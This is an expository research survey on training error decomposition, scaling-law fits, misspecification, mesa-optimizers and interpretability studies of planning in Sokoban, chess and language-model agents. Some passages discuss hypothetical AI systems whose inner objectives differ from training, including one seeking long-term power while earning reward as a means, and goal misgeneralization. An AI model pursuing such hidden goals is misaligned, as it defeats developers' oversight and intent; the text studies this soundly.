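
Many analyses in the review assume that the optimization error is zero. Others compare the returned network with one that the theorist constructs by hand, rather than a sample minimizer. This comparison has produced guarantees that cover all three sources of error, but for a special architecture of many small parallel networks, trained with a form of gradient descent that keeps the parameters within set limits.

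### The decomposition in scaling laws

The best-known use of the decomposition is to predict the loss of large language models. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained over 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters to find out how to divide a fixed computing budget between a larger model and more training data.

Let N be the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Write f_N for the best network with N parameters and f̄ for the network that training returns after one pass through the data. Hoffmann and colleagues write its expected loss as

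$$R(\bar f) = R(f^*) + [R(f_N) - R(f^*)] + [R(\bar f) - R(f_N)].$$

R(f*) is the loss that would remain even with perfect predictions, because text is partly unpredictable. The first bracket is the approximation error. The second combines estimation and optimization error, because one pass through the data never reaches the sample minimizer. Combining them also avoids the problem of ties.

So far this is an identity. The scaling law adds an assumption about how each part shrinks:

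$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}.$$

The exponents here are unrelated to the α in the bound for SGD. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated all five constants from the losses of their models. Based on these estimates and two other methods, they trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It outperformed Gopher, a model four times its size trained with the same amount of computation.

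Fitting such a law is a small learning problem. The hypothesis class is a family of formulas, the sample is a few hundred training runs, and an optimizer searches for the constants. Later researchers have found problems with the formulas, the sample, and the optimization.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found a failure of the search. They reconstructed 240 of the data points from a published figure, refitted the law and got different constants. The original team confirmed the cause: it had averaged the fitting losses where it should have summed them, and this made the optimizer stop too early. Rounding the exponents in the published paper made the fit worse still. Putting Chinchilla's size and data into the original law, with unrounded constants, and into the corrected one gives:

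| Part of the predicted loss | Original constants | Corrected constants |
|---|---|---|
| Irreducible loss, E | 1.693 | 1.817 |
| Size term (approximation) | 0.085 | 0.081 |
| Data term (estimation and optimization) | 0.142 | 0.075 |
| Total | 1.921 | 1.974 |

The totals differ by less than 3%, but the data term falls by almost half. The original constants imply an optimal ratio of about 70 tokens per parameter, and the corrected ones imply about 20, the ratio Hoffmann and colleagues used for Chinchilla.

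The early stopping also made the law's exponent look far too precise. Hoffmann and colleagues reported that the best model size grows as a power of the computing budget, with an exponent between 0.454 and 0.455. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that an interval this narrow would require about 600,000 training runs. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) extracted the data again and found an exponent of about 0.50, with an interval more than forty times as wide as the original. An exponent near 0.50 supports Hoffmann and colleagues' main advice to increase model size and data in equal proportion.

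A small sample of runs can leave the constants uncertain even when the search succeeds. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) built an artificial set of runs for which two versions of the law both came within 1% of the lowest possible fitting loss, which shows that the problem of ties can arise even in a model with only five parameters. When the two versions were extended to 300 times the largest computing budget in the data, their predictions of the computation needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 74.6.

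The formula itself may also be wrong. Adding separate terms for size and data implies that extra data reduces the loss by the same amount in a small model as in a large one. The exact decomposition doesn't require this, because R(f̄) − R(f_N) can depend on N as well as D. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, found that the two do interact, and that increasing both together usually helps more than the additive law predicts. Their law raises the sum of the size and data terms to a power k, which changes how far the predicted loss lies above E:

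$$L(N, D) - E = \left(A N^{-\alpha} + B D^{-\beta}\right)^{k}.$$

With k = 1, this is the original law. For models that were larger, and trained on more data, than any used in the fit, the new formula reduced the average error from 5.17% to 0.70% on one set of runs, but only from 2.46% to 2.31% on another.

Other revisions try to separate what the data term merges. Bryant and Liu (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, come closest to the original three errors. They distinguish D, the number of different training examples, from T, the number of examples seen including repeats, and combine three terms:

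$$h = \frac{a}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{b}{T^{\beta}} + \frac{c\,N^{\gamma}}{D^{\delta}}.$$

The three terms are called undercapacity, undertraining and overfitting, and they correspond roughly to approximation, optimization and estimation error. The overfitting term grows with model size, as estimation error usually does. The predicted loss is E + (L₀ − E)h/(1 + h), where L₀ is the loss of a model that has learned nothing. When h is small, this is close to a plain sum. The formula predicted held-out runs better than its competitors in 16 of 18 tests.

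*How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (Schaipp, 2026) replaces the data term with separate terms for the number of training steps and the number of tokens per step. When the number of tokens per step is optimal, the formula reduces to the original law. On one of two datasets, however, the fitted irreducible loss was close to zero, which would mean that text is almost perfectly predictable, so a formula can fit the total loss well even when its estimates of the separate terms are wrong.

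*Towards Robust Scaling Laws for Optimizers* (Volkova, Safaryan and colleagues, 2026) compares AdamW with four newer optimizers. Switching optimizers had about the same effect as multiplying the amount of data by 1.16 to 2.57, and hardly changed the size term. This fits the view that the data term contains optimization error. The paper also derives a law of the same general shape for gradient descent on a simple quadratic loss. That derivation uses the exact loss instead of a sample, so it contains no estimation error. We therefore can't tell from the shape of the law how much of the data term is estimation error and how much is optimization error.

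### What the sum leaves out

The excess risk compares a network with f*, which is determined by the loss and the distribution of cases. If developers chose the wrong loss, f* is the wrong target. In the line example, a network that returned exactly x² would have zero approximation, estimation and optimization error, but it would still be wrong if its developers had wanted x³.

This gap between the training objective and what the designers wanted is called misspecification. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Alignment via Generalization*, point out that it can persist even without estimation or optimization error. Their main example is a self-driving car that learns to imitate human drivers. Suppose hazards make up 0.1% of driving. Model A has an average loss of 1.00 on ordinary roads and 5 in hazards, while model B has losses of 1.01 and 1. The overall average loss is 1.004 for A and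 1.010 for B, so the training objective favors A, even though it handles hazards much worse.

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua propose to replace the single objective with a large collection of requirements. Each requirement consists of a loss ℓ, a distribution 𝒟 of cases and a threshold τ for the highest acceptable average loss. A further distribution, 𝒯, says how likely each requirement is to come up. The aim is to find a network f that minimizes the probability of violating a requirement drawn from 𝒯:

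$$\Pr_{(\ell,\mathcal{D},\tau)\sim\mathcal{T}}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}[\ell(f,x)] > \tau\Big].$$

In the driving example, the requirements could be separate thresholds of 1.05 for ordinary roads and 2 for hazards. Model B meets both, but model A fails the one for hazards. Model A can't make up for that failure by driving even more like a human on ordinary roads.

They call this Aligned-PAC learning, after the standard "probably approximately correct" theory of learning from samples. In the standard theory, cases are drawn from a single distribution. Aligned-PAC learning adds a level of sampling, in which requirements are drawn from 𝒯 before cases are drawn for each requirement. Just as a network can do well on its training cases and badly on new ones, it can meet its training requirements and fail new ones. Developers therefore need to know how many requirements to sample as well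 as how many cases.

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua answer both questions for testing a finished network. Suppose all losses and thresholds lie between 0 and 1, and developers want to detect a network that exceeds the threshold by more than 0.1 on over 10% of requirements. They draw 60 new requirements, test the network on 35 new cases for each, and accept it only if its average loss on every requirement meets the threshold. With 35 cases, they detect a violation of that size at least half the time. Such a network therefore has at least a 5% chance of failing on each requirement drawn, and its chance of passing all 60 is at most 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6%. The guarantee holds only if developers finalize the network before drawing the test. If they use the results to improve it, they need new requirements for the next test.

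Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua give a procedure that trains a series of models, puts more weight on the requirements that earlier models failed, and picks one of the models at random for each use. They prove that this mixture meets every training requirement on average, assuming that some single model could meet all the requirements by some margin and that ordinary training finds a good enough model for every weighting. The proof does not cover new requirements, and how many training requirements a network needs before it will also meet new ones remains an open problem.

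All of these guarantees are relative to 𝒯, which the designers choose. Many near-copies of the same requirement add little, and a network that meets almost every requirement in 𝒯 can still fail at something the designers cared about but left out.

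## When a trained policy has a search and an objective of its own

Excess risk measures a policy by the training loss, and it applies equally to a policy that searches and to one that only looks up answers. Whether a policy has a search and an objective of its own depends instead on the calculation it carries out when it runs.

### Definitions by structure and by behavior

Hubinger and colleagues define a mesa-optimizer as a trained network that searches internally, using an objective "explicitly represented within the system." The term refers to the whole network, not to a smaller agent inside it.

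They contrast this objective with the network's behavioral objective, which they define as whatever perfect inverse reinforcement learning would recover. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from observed actions. Almost anything has a behavioral objective. For a bottle cap, it could be a reward of 1 for doing exactly what the bottle cap does and 0 for anything else, which is a correct description but not a useful one.

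Other researchers deliberately define goals by behavior. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes one such measure, by MacDermott and colleagues. Under this measure, an agent is goal-directed to the extent that assuming a utility function helps to predict what it does. The right-end planner and the table of "go right" entries from the five-cell example get the same score because they make the same moves.

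Behavioral measures don't require access to the network, and they may be enough to predict behavior in familiar situations. But Arghal and colleagues point out that an agent may fail at a task because it lacks the ability, not the goal. It may also behave well in a test because that serves a different goal.

The structural definition leads Hubinger and colleagues to expect that in new situations a mesa-optimizer will keep pursuing its own objective more reliably than a policy without one, because it calculates its actions from that objective. If someone adds two cells at the right of the row, the right-end planner goes on to cell 7, provided its internal model includes the new cells. The table has no entries beyond cell 5. This kind of test gives evidence about structure but can't settle it, since a simple rule such as "always go right" would also reach cell 7.

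The definition has weak points. Hubinger and colleagues assume that search is enough to produce coherent objectives, but say in a footnote that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient. *Searching for Search* objects that "we don't even know what 'search' is", and that search algorithms seem much more varied than the usual examples suggest.

### Answers worked out in advance

An amortized policy maps inputs directly to good outputs, without searching when it runs. Someone could build one from the coin planner by running the planner once for each of the 20 combinations of agent cell and coin cell in which the agent isn't already on the coin, and recording its first move each time. The resulting 20-entry table makes the same moves as the planner wherever the coin is in the row, but all the search happened while the table was being built.

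Training can have a similar result without anyone writing a planner first. The optimizer searches over parameters, and the parameters it finds may encode good responses rather than a method for finding them.

As the row gets longer, the table needs more memory and the planner needs more computation. In a row of 1,000 cells, the full table would need 999,000 entries. A planner that tried every sequence of up to 999 moves would have to check about 2⁹⁹⁹ of them, which is impossible. Practical search algorithms therefore use heuristics, which are rules of thumb about which candidates to examine. A trained network could store such heuristics in its parameters.

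The line between search and amortization is less sharp than the five-cell policies suggest. A network that generates ten plans and picks the best meets the structural definition, but most of its skill may lie in generating ten good plans out of an enormous number of possible ones, and that part could be fully amortized.

### Retargeting

If a policy has a search and a separate objective, it should be possible to change the objective without changing the search. *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (Wentworth, 2022) proposes this as a way to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Researchers would find the system's internal concept for the intended goal, find its search process, and then make that concept the search's objective. Wentworth assumes that the system has concepts people can identify and a search that accepts different goals. He stresses that someone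 would still have to choose the right goal.

The same operation can test how a policy works. In the coin planner, a researcher could replace the rule "score 1 for touching the coin's cell" with "score 1 for touching cell 1." With the rest unchanged, the planner would find the two moves to the left from cell 3. Replacing the right-end planner's scoring rule would have the same effect. The table has no such rule. A researcher could change its entries to "go left", but would then have worked out the moves and written a new policy.

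The test can give a false positive. Suppose the researcher changes the coin's position in the planner's internal model from cell 5 to cell 1. The planner turns left because its information about the coin's position has changed, but its criterion is still the coin. The 20-entry table, which doesn't search, also turns left if someone overwrites the coin position it receives as input.

A better test uses an objective whose answer the policy is unlikely to have stored, such as "touch cell 2 and then cell 4." A planner that checks its sixteen sequences against this objective finds left, right, right, while the 20-entry table has no entry for the objective.

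False negatives are also possible. A version of the right-end planner might learn to save time by considering only the four sequences that begin with two moves right. It would still compare candidates by an explicit criterion, but if the criterion became "touch cell 1", none of its candidates could succeed, and it would never turn left.

One commenter on Wentworth's post expects this problem to be common, and gives the chess program Stockfish as an example. Stockfish combines search with heuristics specialized for winning. Someone who wanted it to maximize the largest number of pawns it ever has could keep the search, but many of the heuristics and the table of solved endgames would be useless. Another commenter argues that training will favor specialized heuristics because they save computation.

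Wentworth replies that useful heuristics often depend more on the environment than on the goal. In a maze, straight-line distance helps guide the search to any destination, and a program can derive this heuristic automatically by ignoring the walls. He also expects advanced systems to solve problems by breaking them into subproblems, which requires a search that can take many goals. Retargeting would then mean changing only the goal of the outermost search, which would still set its own subgoals.

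His critic accepts that this design is possible but expects trained systems to depend more on specialized knowledge. The disagreement is partly about future systems, so studying existing networks can't settle it. In any case, a policy that searches could fail a retargeting test, and one that doesn't search could pass a weak one.

### Inferring a goal from behavior alone

Retargeting requires access to the policy's internal calculation. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows how little an observer can conclude without that access. The paper is mainly about learning what humans want from what they do, but the mathematics applies to any agent.

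They start by giving the observer all possible behavioral evidence. The observer knows the agent's complete policy π and how the environment responds to each action, but not how the agent arrives at its actions.

They then describe the agent as a pair (p, R). The reward function R assigns a number between −1 and 1 to each action in each situation. The planner p is a function that turns any reward function into a policy, and it contains all of the agent's competence and all of its mistakes. A pair fits the observed behavior if

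$$p(R) = \pi.$$

Armstrong and Mindermann put no limits on the planner, because the agent may be irrational. As a result, every reward function fits the agent's behavior. For any reward function R, there is a planner that produces the policy π whatever reward function it is given, so pairing that planner with R also produces π. Further observation can't rule out any of these pairs, since the observer already knows the whole policy.

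Three pairs that produce "always go right" in the five-cell row show how different the possible explanations are:

| Planner | Reward for moving right | Reward for moving left | Resulting move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the action with the highest reward | 1 | 0 | Right |
| Ignores its reward | 0 | 0 | Right |
| Picks the action with the lowest reward | −1 | 0 | Right |

The maximizer's reward is 1 for doing what the agent does anyway, which is the same trivial objective that Hubinger and colleagues assign to the bottle cap. The minimizer has the opposite reward and makes the worst available move by that reward at every step.

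Standard inverse reinforcement learning avoids this problem by assuming that the agent always or usually chooses the best actions. This assumption excludes the minimizer and the planner that ignores its reward, but it can lead to wrong answers about agents that make systematic mistakes, as people do.

*Strong implication of preference uncertainty* points out that if two theories in physics agreed on every possible observation, it would make no practical difference which was right. Two theories of an agent's preferences can differ in practice even if they predict the same behavior, because someone may want to act on the agent's behalf. For example, an agent that maximizes a reward behaves the same as one that minimizes the negative of that reward, but a helper who maximizes the first agent's reward will do the opposite of one who maximizes the second's.

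Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem to quantify this risk. Regret is the return a helper could have earned under the true reward minus the return it did earn. Whatever a completely uninformed helper does, its regret is at least half the largest possible regret under some reward function. For example, suppose the helper chooses once between left and right, and one move earns 1 and the other −1. The largest possible regret is 2. A helper that flips a fair coin earns 0 on average instead of 1, so its regret is 1, and it can't guarantee a lower regret without information about the reward.

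The obvious remedy is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, K, which is the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of an object. Take any pair (p, R) that fits the behavior. A short program can run p on R to obtain π, and a few more instructions turn π into any of the pairs in the table. If d is one of those pairs and c is the length of the extra instructions, then

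$$K(d) \le K(p, R) + c.$$

This is true even when (p, R) is the simplest pair that fits, so each pair in the table is within c of the minimum. Reversing a pair also takes only a few instructions. The planner −p flips the sign of its reward and then does what p would do, so (−p, −R) gives the same behavior as (p, R) and is almost exactly as simple. A preference for simplicity therefore can't be used even to distinguish a reward function from its negative.

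The size of c depends on the programming language, and someone could invent a language in which the correct pair has a one-character name. Armstrong and Mindermann assume a reasonable language, in which operations such as picking the highest number or reversing a sign take little code.

So far, the argument shows only that simplicity produces near-ties. The last step is a conjecture that a pair people would consider a reasonable description of a human is much more complex than the pairs in the table, so a preference for simplicity would count against it. A reasonable pair has to specify the size of each human bias in each situation, such as how much an irrelevant number changes what a person will pay for chocolate and for wine. It also has to specify what counts as a mistake, which people disagree about both between and within cultures.

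The conjecture is plausible for humans but less so for a simple artificial agent, because "Maximize, with a reward of 1 for reaching the right end" is also a short description. In the five-cell row, simplicity leaves the question open and doesn't favor a wrong answer.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about which rewards are likely and what approximately rational behavior looks like. People presumably rely on shared assumptions like these when they judge one another's motives.

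### What access to the internals adds

The observer in this argument sees what the planner does with the agent's actual reward, but not what it would do with a different one. A researcher can find this out by retargeting the agent. Suppose the researcher finds where the agent stores its reward and replaces it with 1 for left and 0 for right. The maximizer now goes left, while the minimizer and the planner that ignores its reward still go right. The researcher then tries 1 for right and 0 for left. Now the minimizer goes left, and the planner that ignores its reward still goes right. These two interventions distinguish all three planners, although their original behavior was identical.

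Knowing a policy's internals can also show, without any intervention, that it doesn't have both a search and an objective of its own. If the policy is a table of moves, no part of it holds a reward, and describing it as a maximizer is at best a convenient summary.

But someone still has to decide where the objective ends and the planner begins. The coin planner carries out the quickest of the sequences that score 1. A variant might subtract 0.1 from the score for every step and carry out the highest-scoring sequence. In the five-cell row, both would always make the same moves, although the preference for speed is in the planner in the first case and in the objective in the second. A researcher can see this difference in readable code. A neural network has no labels, and the same group of numbers may help both to propose an action and to score it.

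Calling a stored quantity a reward to maximize or a penalty to minimize is also a convention, but a harmless one. Both descriptions lead to the same predictions once a researcher knows how the network responds to changes in that quantity.

Knowing the internals also leaves part of Armstrong and Mindermann's original question unanswered, namely which reward a helper should pursue on a person's behalf. Even a complete description of the person's brain would not determine which of its tendencies to count as preferences and which as mistakes.

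Researchers looking inside networks have found several things that are easy to confuse. A network has a plan if it contains information about its future actions that influences what it does now. It is searching if it also compares alternative plans. The objective it uses to compare them may be separate from the rest of the calculation, and a separate objective may be replaceable. Evidence of a plan is not by itself evidence of a search, a separate objective or a replaceable one.

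### Plans and search in Sokoban agents

The most detailed evidence comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small grid with walls. Boxes can't be pulled, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. Two studies in 2025 examined networks with the same design, the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC). A DRC has three layers whose memory is laid out like the board, and it runs through them three times before each move. These networks learned to play through reinforcement learning, without being given a planning algorithm or an explicit model of the game.

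*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) sets three conditions for planning. The agent must form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and act on them.

To look for plans, they trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a particular piece of information from a network's internal activity. One probe predicted, for every square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, if it ever did. Another predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Each probe received only the 32 numbers that the layer stored for that square, but did far better than similar probes that received the board itself, which suggests that the network had already computed much of this information.

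The decoded plans usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. When Bush and colleagues made the agent wait five steps before acting, the plans became more accurate over the 15 extra passes through the network. During training, the plans became decodable at about the same time as the agent began to solve more levels when given extra time.

Next, they tested whether the plans affected behavior. They built levels with a short route and a long one, which the agent normally solved by the short route. They then added the probes' directions to the network's memory to mark the short route as unused and the start of the long route as part of the plan. An intervention counted as a success only if the agent then took the long route and solved the level. The table gives the success rates over 200 levels of each kind, with random directions of similar size for comparison.

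| Layer changed | Agent's route, trained probe | Agent's route, random | Box's route, trained probe | Box's route, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The results for random directions varied a lot between sets, but the averages for the trained probes were clearly higher. This is strong evidence that the agent has plans and acts on them.

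The evidence for a search is weaker. Bush and colleagues show examples in which a decoded plan starts along an obvious route, runs into a problem and changes. Several plans appear to grow at once, forward from boxes and backward from targets. These examples suggest a search in which the agent evaluates plans, but they don't show how the network evaluates them. The interventions also didn't change the agent's goal, since it still had to put every box on a target.

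*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) explains much of the algorithm in another DRC network. Each of the network's three layers stores 32 maps of the board, called channels. The researchers inspected all 96 and found that 59 held parts of the plan. For example, high activity at a square in a "box right" channel means that a box at that square will move right. Anyone who knows a channel's label can read its map directly, without a probe.

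To check the labels, the researchers erased the information that channels carried over from the previous step. Erasing it in the 59 path channels reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Erasing it in a random 37 of the path channels still caused a drop of 41.3%, so the difference wasn't only due to the number of channels. The researchers also changed the channels directly to make the agent take a different action. This worked 86.3% of the time for box movements, compared with 82.5% when they used probes.

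From the connections between channels, they reconstructed how the network builds its plan:

1. The connections from the input activate short pieces of path next to boxes, targets and the agent.
2. Other connections extend each piece by one square at a time, forward from boxes and backward from targets. Extensions in a straight line are stronger than turns, so paths tend to turn only when the way ahead is blocked.
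3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative activity, which spreads back along a path that leads to them and erases it. A different path can then take over.
4. Where two paths call for different moves at the same square, each suppresses the other until only the stronger one is left.

Taufeeque and colleagues tested the last step in a level with two equally good routes for a box. Both routes were active at first, but within a few steps the slightly stronger one had suppressed the other. When they removed the connections between the two directions, both routes stayed active. They also used their description of the extension step to adapt the network, which was trained on 10 × 10 boards, to larger ones. It solved a 40 × 40 level once they multiplied the extension connections by 1.4. They found the same main components in four other networks trained from different starting points.

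This is a search in the ordinary sense, because the network generates pieces of path, extends them and discards the worse ones while it runs. Unlike the five-cell planners, it doesn't list complete plans and score them one by one.

Taufeeque and colleagues go further and say they have found a mesa-optimizer. They regard the activity in the path channels as a learned value function, meaning an estimate of how good each move is. The activity rises along paths that reach targets, falls along paths that hit obstacles, and determines which path the agent takes. It differs from the training reward, which subtracted 0.1 for every step, because it doesn't reflect the length of a path at all. The agent still tends to choose short paths, but only because they connect to their targets sooner and so get a head start on longer ones. The researchers used this to make the agent choose the longer of two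 routes.

Whether the network has a separate objective depends on how strictly one reads the definition. The network compares paths using numbers in its path channels, but the same numbers also represent the paths, so the plan and its score are not separate. The aim of putting boxes on targets is built into the connections that start paths at targets and stop them at walls, and the preference for short paths comes from the timing of the search. The study did not replace this aim with another, for example by making the agent push boxes into corners. It gives good evidence of plans and search and arguable evidence of an inner objective, but no evidence that the objective can be replaced.

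### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that combines a neural network with a hand-written tree search. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) studied only the network that proposes moves, which has about 109 million parameters in 15 layers. Given a position, it assigns a probability to every legal move in a single pass, so any look-ahead has to happen within that pass. The study extends earlier work by Jenner and colleagues, who had found signs that the network uses information about the player's move after the next one.

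Cruz mainly used activation patching, on puzzles with a known best line of play. In this method, the researcher changes the position slightly so that the best move is no longer best, runs the network on both versions, and copies the activity for one square from the changed version into the original. If the network then gives the correct move a much lower probability, its choice must have depended on information in that square's activity.

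In many puzzles, the squares of later moves mattered in this way before any piece had moved there. The effect appeared for the third and fifth moves and, more weakly, for the seventh. These numbers count both players' moves, so the seventh is the player's own fourth. Linear probes could also decode future moves, but with low accuracy for the seventh. Cruz found no significant direct effect for the squares of the opponent's replies when these differed from the player's squares, although probes could partly decode them.

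The network has many attention heads, which move information between squares. One head in the twelfth layer appeared to carry information from the squares of later moves back to the square of the first move. It did so for similar move patterns early and late in the line, and it had more influence when the line ended in checkmate. Another head was more active when there was no checkmate.

Cruz tested whether the network compares alternatives by collecting 609 puzzles in which it was about equally likely to choose either of two good lines of play. Patching the square of the third move in one line often made the network more likely to choose the first move of the other line. The network's choice of first move therefore depends partly on the moves that would follow.

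This is evidence of partial plans and of competition between at least two of them, but it doesn't reveal an algorithm that generates and scores lines of play. Cruz says the study cannot distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching. A network could learn from experience that certain arrangements of pieces favor a certain first move, and the squares of later moves would then matter because they are part of the arrangement. Cruz didn't identify a separate objective or try to replace one.

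### A language model in a grid world

Arghal and colleagues looked for signs of goals in GPT-OSS-20B, a language model from OpenAI with public weights. The model received a text grid showing walls, its own position and a goal square, and reasoned in writing before each move. The grids ranged in size from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 and in layout from open spaces to mazes.

The researchers first tested the model's behavior. The model made fewer optimal moves in larger grids and in those with more walls. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in all 100 attempts.

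When Arghal and colleagues removed the door and left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17% of attempts, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were toward the key. They suggest that the model learned to associate keys with progress in games. Someone judging only by the model's behavior might call the key a weak second goal, but a habit could produce the same moves.

They then trained probes to reconstruct the grid from the model's internal activity just before it began to reason. A small neural network probe identified about 70% of cells correctly, and up to 75.7% in 11 × 11 grids, where a linear probe identified 39.1%. The reconstructed maps showed walls imprecisely but placed the agent and the goal within two cells of their true positions on average.

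Such maps can help to show whether a model makes poor moves because it has poor information or because it isn't pursuing a goal. On average, 82.5% of the model's moves were optimal on the reconstructed map. Among the moves that were not optimal in the real grid, an average of 57.9% were optimal on the map, which is consistent with the model heading for the goal with a distorted picture of the grid. However, the model's moves usually matched the best route in the real grid more often than the best route on the map, so the map is an imperfect record of whatever the model used.

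Another decoder predicted the model's next ten moves all at once. Using activity recorded after reasoning, it got the first move right 66.5% of the time, compared with 41.5% using activity from before reasoning and 25% for random guesses. Its best accuracy for five moves in a row was 7.3%, using activity from before reasoning, compared with about 0.1% for random guesses. The activity therefore contains some information about later moves, but far less than in the Sokoban agents.

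The interventions were also less successful. Arghal and colleagues ran the model on grids in which they had moved the agent or the goal, and copied the resulting activity into the original run. This changed the model's choices only when they copied all layers at once, and only at the grid's text or the token just before the answer. Changing one layer at the positions their probes had read from had no effect. A probe can decode information that the model doesn't use at that point, so the decoded maps and plans may not guide its moves.

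The study therefore found a rough map and weak signs of plans, but it did not identify a search. The model's written reasoning could contain one, since a model can try out routes in text, but the probes were not designed to detect that. The study also did not find a separate internal objective. The goal came from the prompt, and the model generally headed for the goal square wherever the researchers put it. Moving the goal square, like moving the coin in the five-cell row, changes the policy's input, and a planner and a large enough table would respond to that change in the same way.

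## What the training-level decomposition says about the trained policy

A trained policy is a function from inputs to actions, so its excess risk splits into approximation, estimation and optimization error whatever goes on inside it. In the five-cell game, let an episode's loss be 1 minus its return, so that the loss is 0 if the agent reaches the coin and 1 if it doesn't. Some policy always reaches the coin, so a policy's excess risk is the probability that it misses.

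### Policies with the same excess risk

With the coin always in cell 5, the table, the coin planner and the right-end planner reach it every time. Their excess risk is zero, and so are its three terms. The approximation error is zero because the network can represent a policy that always reaches the coin. The estimation and optimization errors are zero because every episode has the same layout, so any policy that is perfect on the sample is also perfect in expectation.

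The right-end planner and the table make the same moves in this row wherever the coin is. Each term in the decomposition is a difference between expected losses, which depend only on what a policy does, so the decomposition could not distinguish these two under any distribution of coin positions. The coin planner moves differently when the coin is somewhere else, but those cases had zero probability in training, so they did not affect the expected losses.

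*The price of knowing how a network computes* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares a small recurrent network, whose units feed back into each other, with a one-way chain. After a fixed delay, both produce the same outputs with exactly the same probabilities, so an experimenter who only sets the input and reads the output at that delay cannot tell which network it is, however many trials they run. If they can also record a single internal unit, about 17 trials are enough to identify the network with odds of 20 to 1.

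Ordinary training produces such differences too. He et al. trained 30 recurrent networks to track whether a sequence of bits contained an odd or even number of ones. All 30 reached 100% accuracy, but they differed in how many units carried the answer. These are differences in mechanism rather than in goals. But an inner objective would be part of the mechanism, so a measure that depends only on outputs can't detect it.

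A policy can change internally during training while its excess risk stays about the same. In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) trained agents to reach a piece of cheese in a grid. They tracked regret (the shortfall from the best possible expected return) and an estimate of complexity based on how many nearby parameter settings do almost as well. After the agents learned to go straight to the cheese, their behavior and regret barely changed, but the complexity estimate gradually fell in every run. Elliott and colleagues attribute this to training finding simpler representations of the same policy.

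The forum post *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* describes a similar tie between hypothetical AI systems with more complex motives. One wants reward itself, another wants long-term power and earns reward as a means to it, and a third pursues a mix of things that training tended to reward. If all three behaved identically in training, they would have equal excess risk on the training distribution.

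### Moving the coin in 1% of episodes

Suppose the coin is in cell 1 in 1% of episodes and in cell 5 in the rest. The coin planner still reaches it every time. The table and the right-end planner miss it when it is in cell 1, so each has an excess risk of 0.01.

Which term this 0.01 belongs to depends on how the policy was trained. If it was trained on 100 episodes from the same mixture, the chance that none of them had a left-end coin is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. If there is no such coin in the sample, always going right has a sample loss of zero. By the usual convention, a network with the lowest possible sample loss counts as fully optimized, so the 0.01 is then estimation error.

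If the 100 episodes did include a left-end coin, only a policy that collects coins at both ends could have a sample loss of zero. An optimizer that returned the table would have failed to find one, and the 0.01 would be optimization error. Alternatively, the network might not receive the coin's position as an input. Four moves aren't enough to visit both ends, so no policy without that information could do better than always going right, and the 0.01 would be approximation error.

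Finally, the designers might have excluded left-end coins from training. Then the excess risk on the training distribution is zero, and so are all three terms. The failure appears only when someone moves the coin after training, so it is due to distribution shift.

| How training was set up | Label for the 0.01 |
|---|---|
| Episodes from the mixture, with no left-end coin among the 100 | Estimation error |
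| Episodes from the mixture, with at least one left-end coin | Optimization error |
| Episodes from the mixture, with the coin's position hidden from the network | Approximation error |
| Left-end coins excluded from training | None of the three (distribution shift) |

In every row, training could produce either the same table of "go right" entries or the right-end planner. If the last case is also measured by the mixture, the 0.01 still differs from ordinary estimation error, which normally shrinks as the sample grows because the sample comes from the distribution used to measure the loss. With 1,000 episodes from the mixture, the chance of seeing no left-end coin falls to about 1 in 23,000. If the designers excluded such coins, even a million episodes would not reduce the error.

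The labels therefore help us decide what to change about training, but they don't show whether the policy that went right was following a table or a plan.

The agents that Elliott and colleagues trained show how this can happen outside a toy example. In their main experiment, the cheese was in the top-left corner in 40% of episodes and at a random position in the other 60%. In many training runs, the agent spent a long phase heading for the corner, passing through the cheese if it lay on the way. If training had stopped there, the agent's regret would have counted as optimization error. If the cheese had always been in the corner during training, the same behavior would have produced no regret, and moving the cheese later would have been distribution shift.

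*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version of the moved-coin calculation. Suppose there is a true goal and a proxy goal, such as the coin and the right end, with returns between 0 and 1. Let α be the share of training levels in which pursuing the proxy can reduce the true return. A policy that always pursues the proxy loses at most 1 in those levels and nothing in the others, so its average training return is within α of the best possible.

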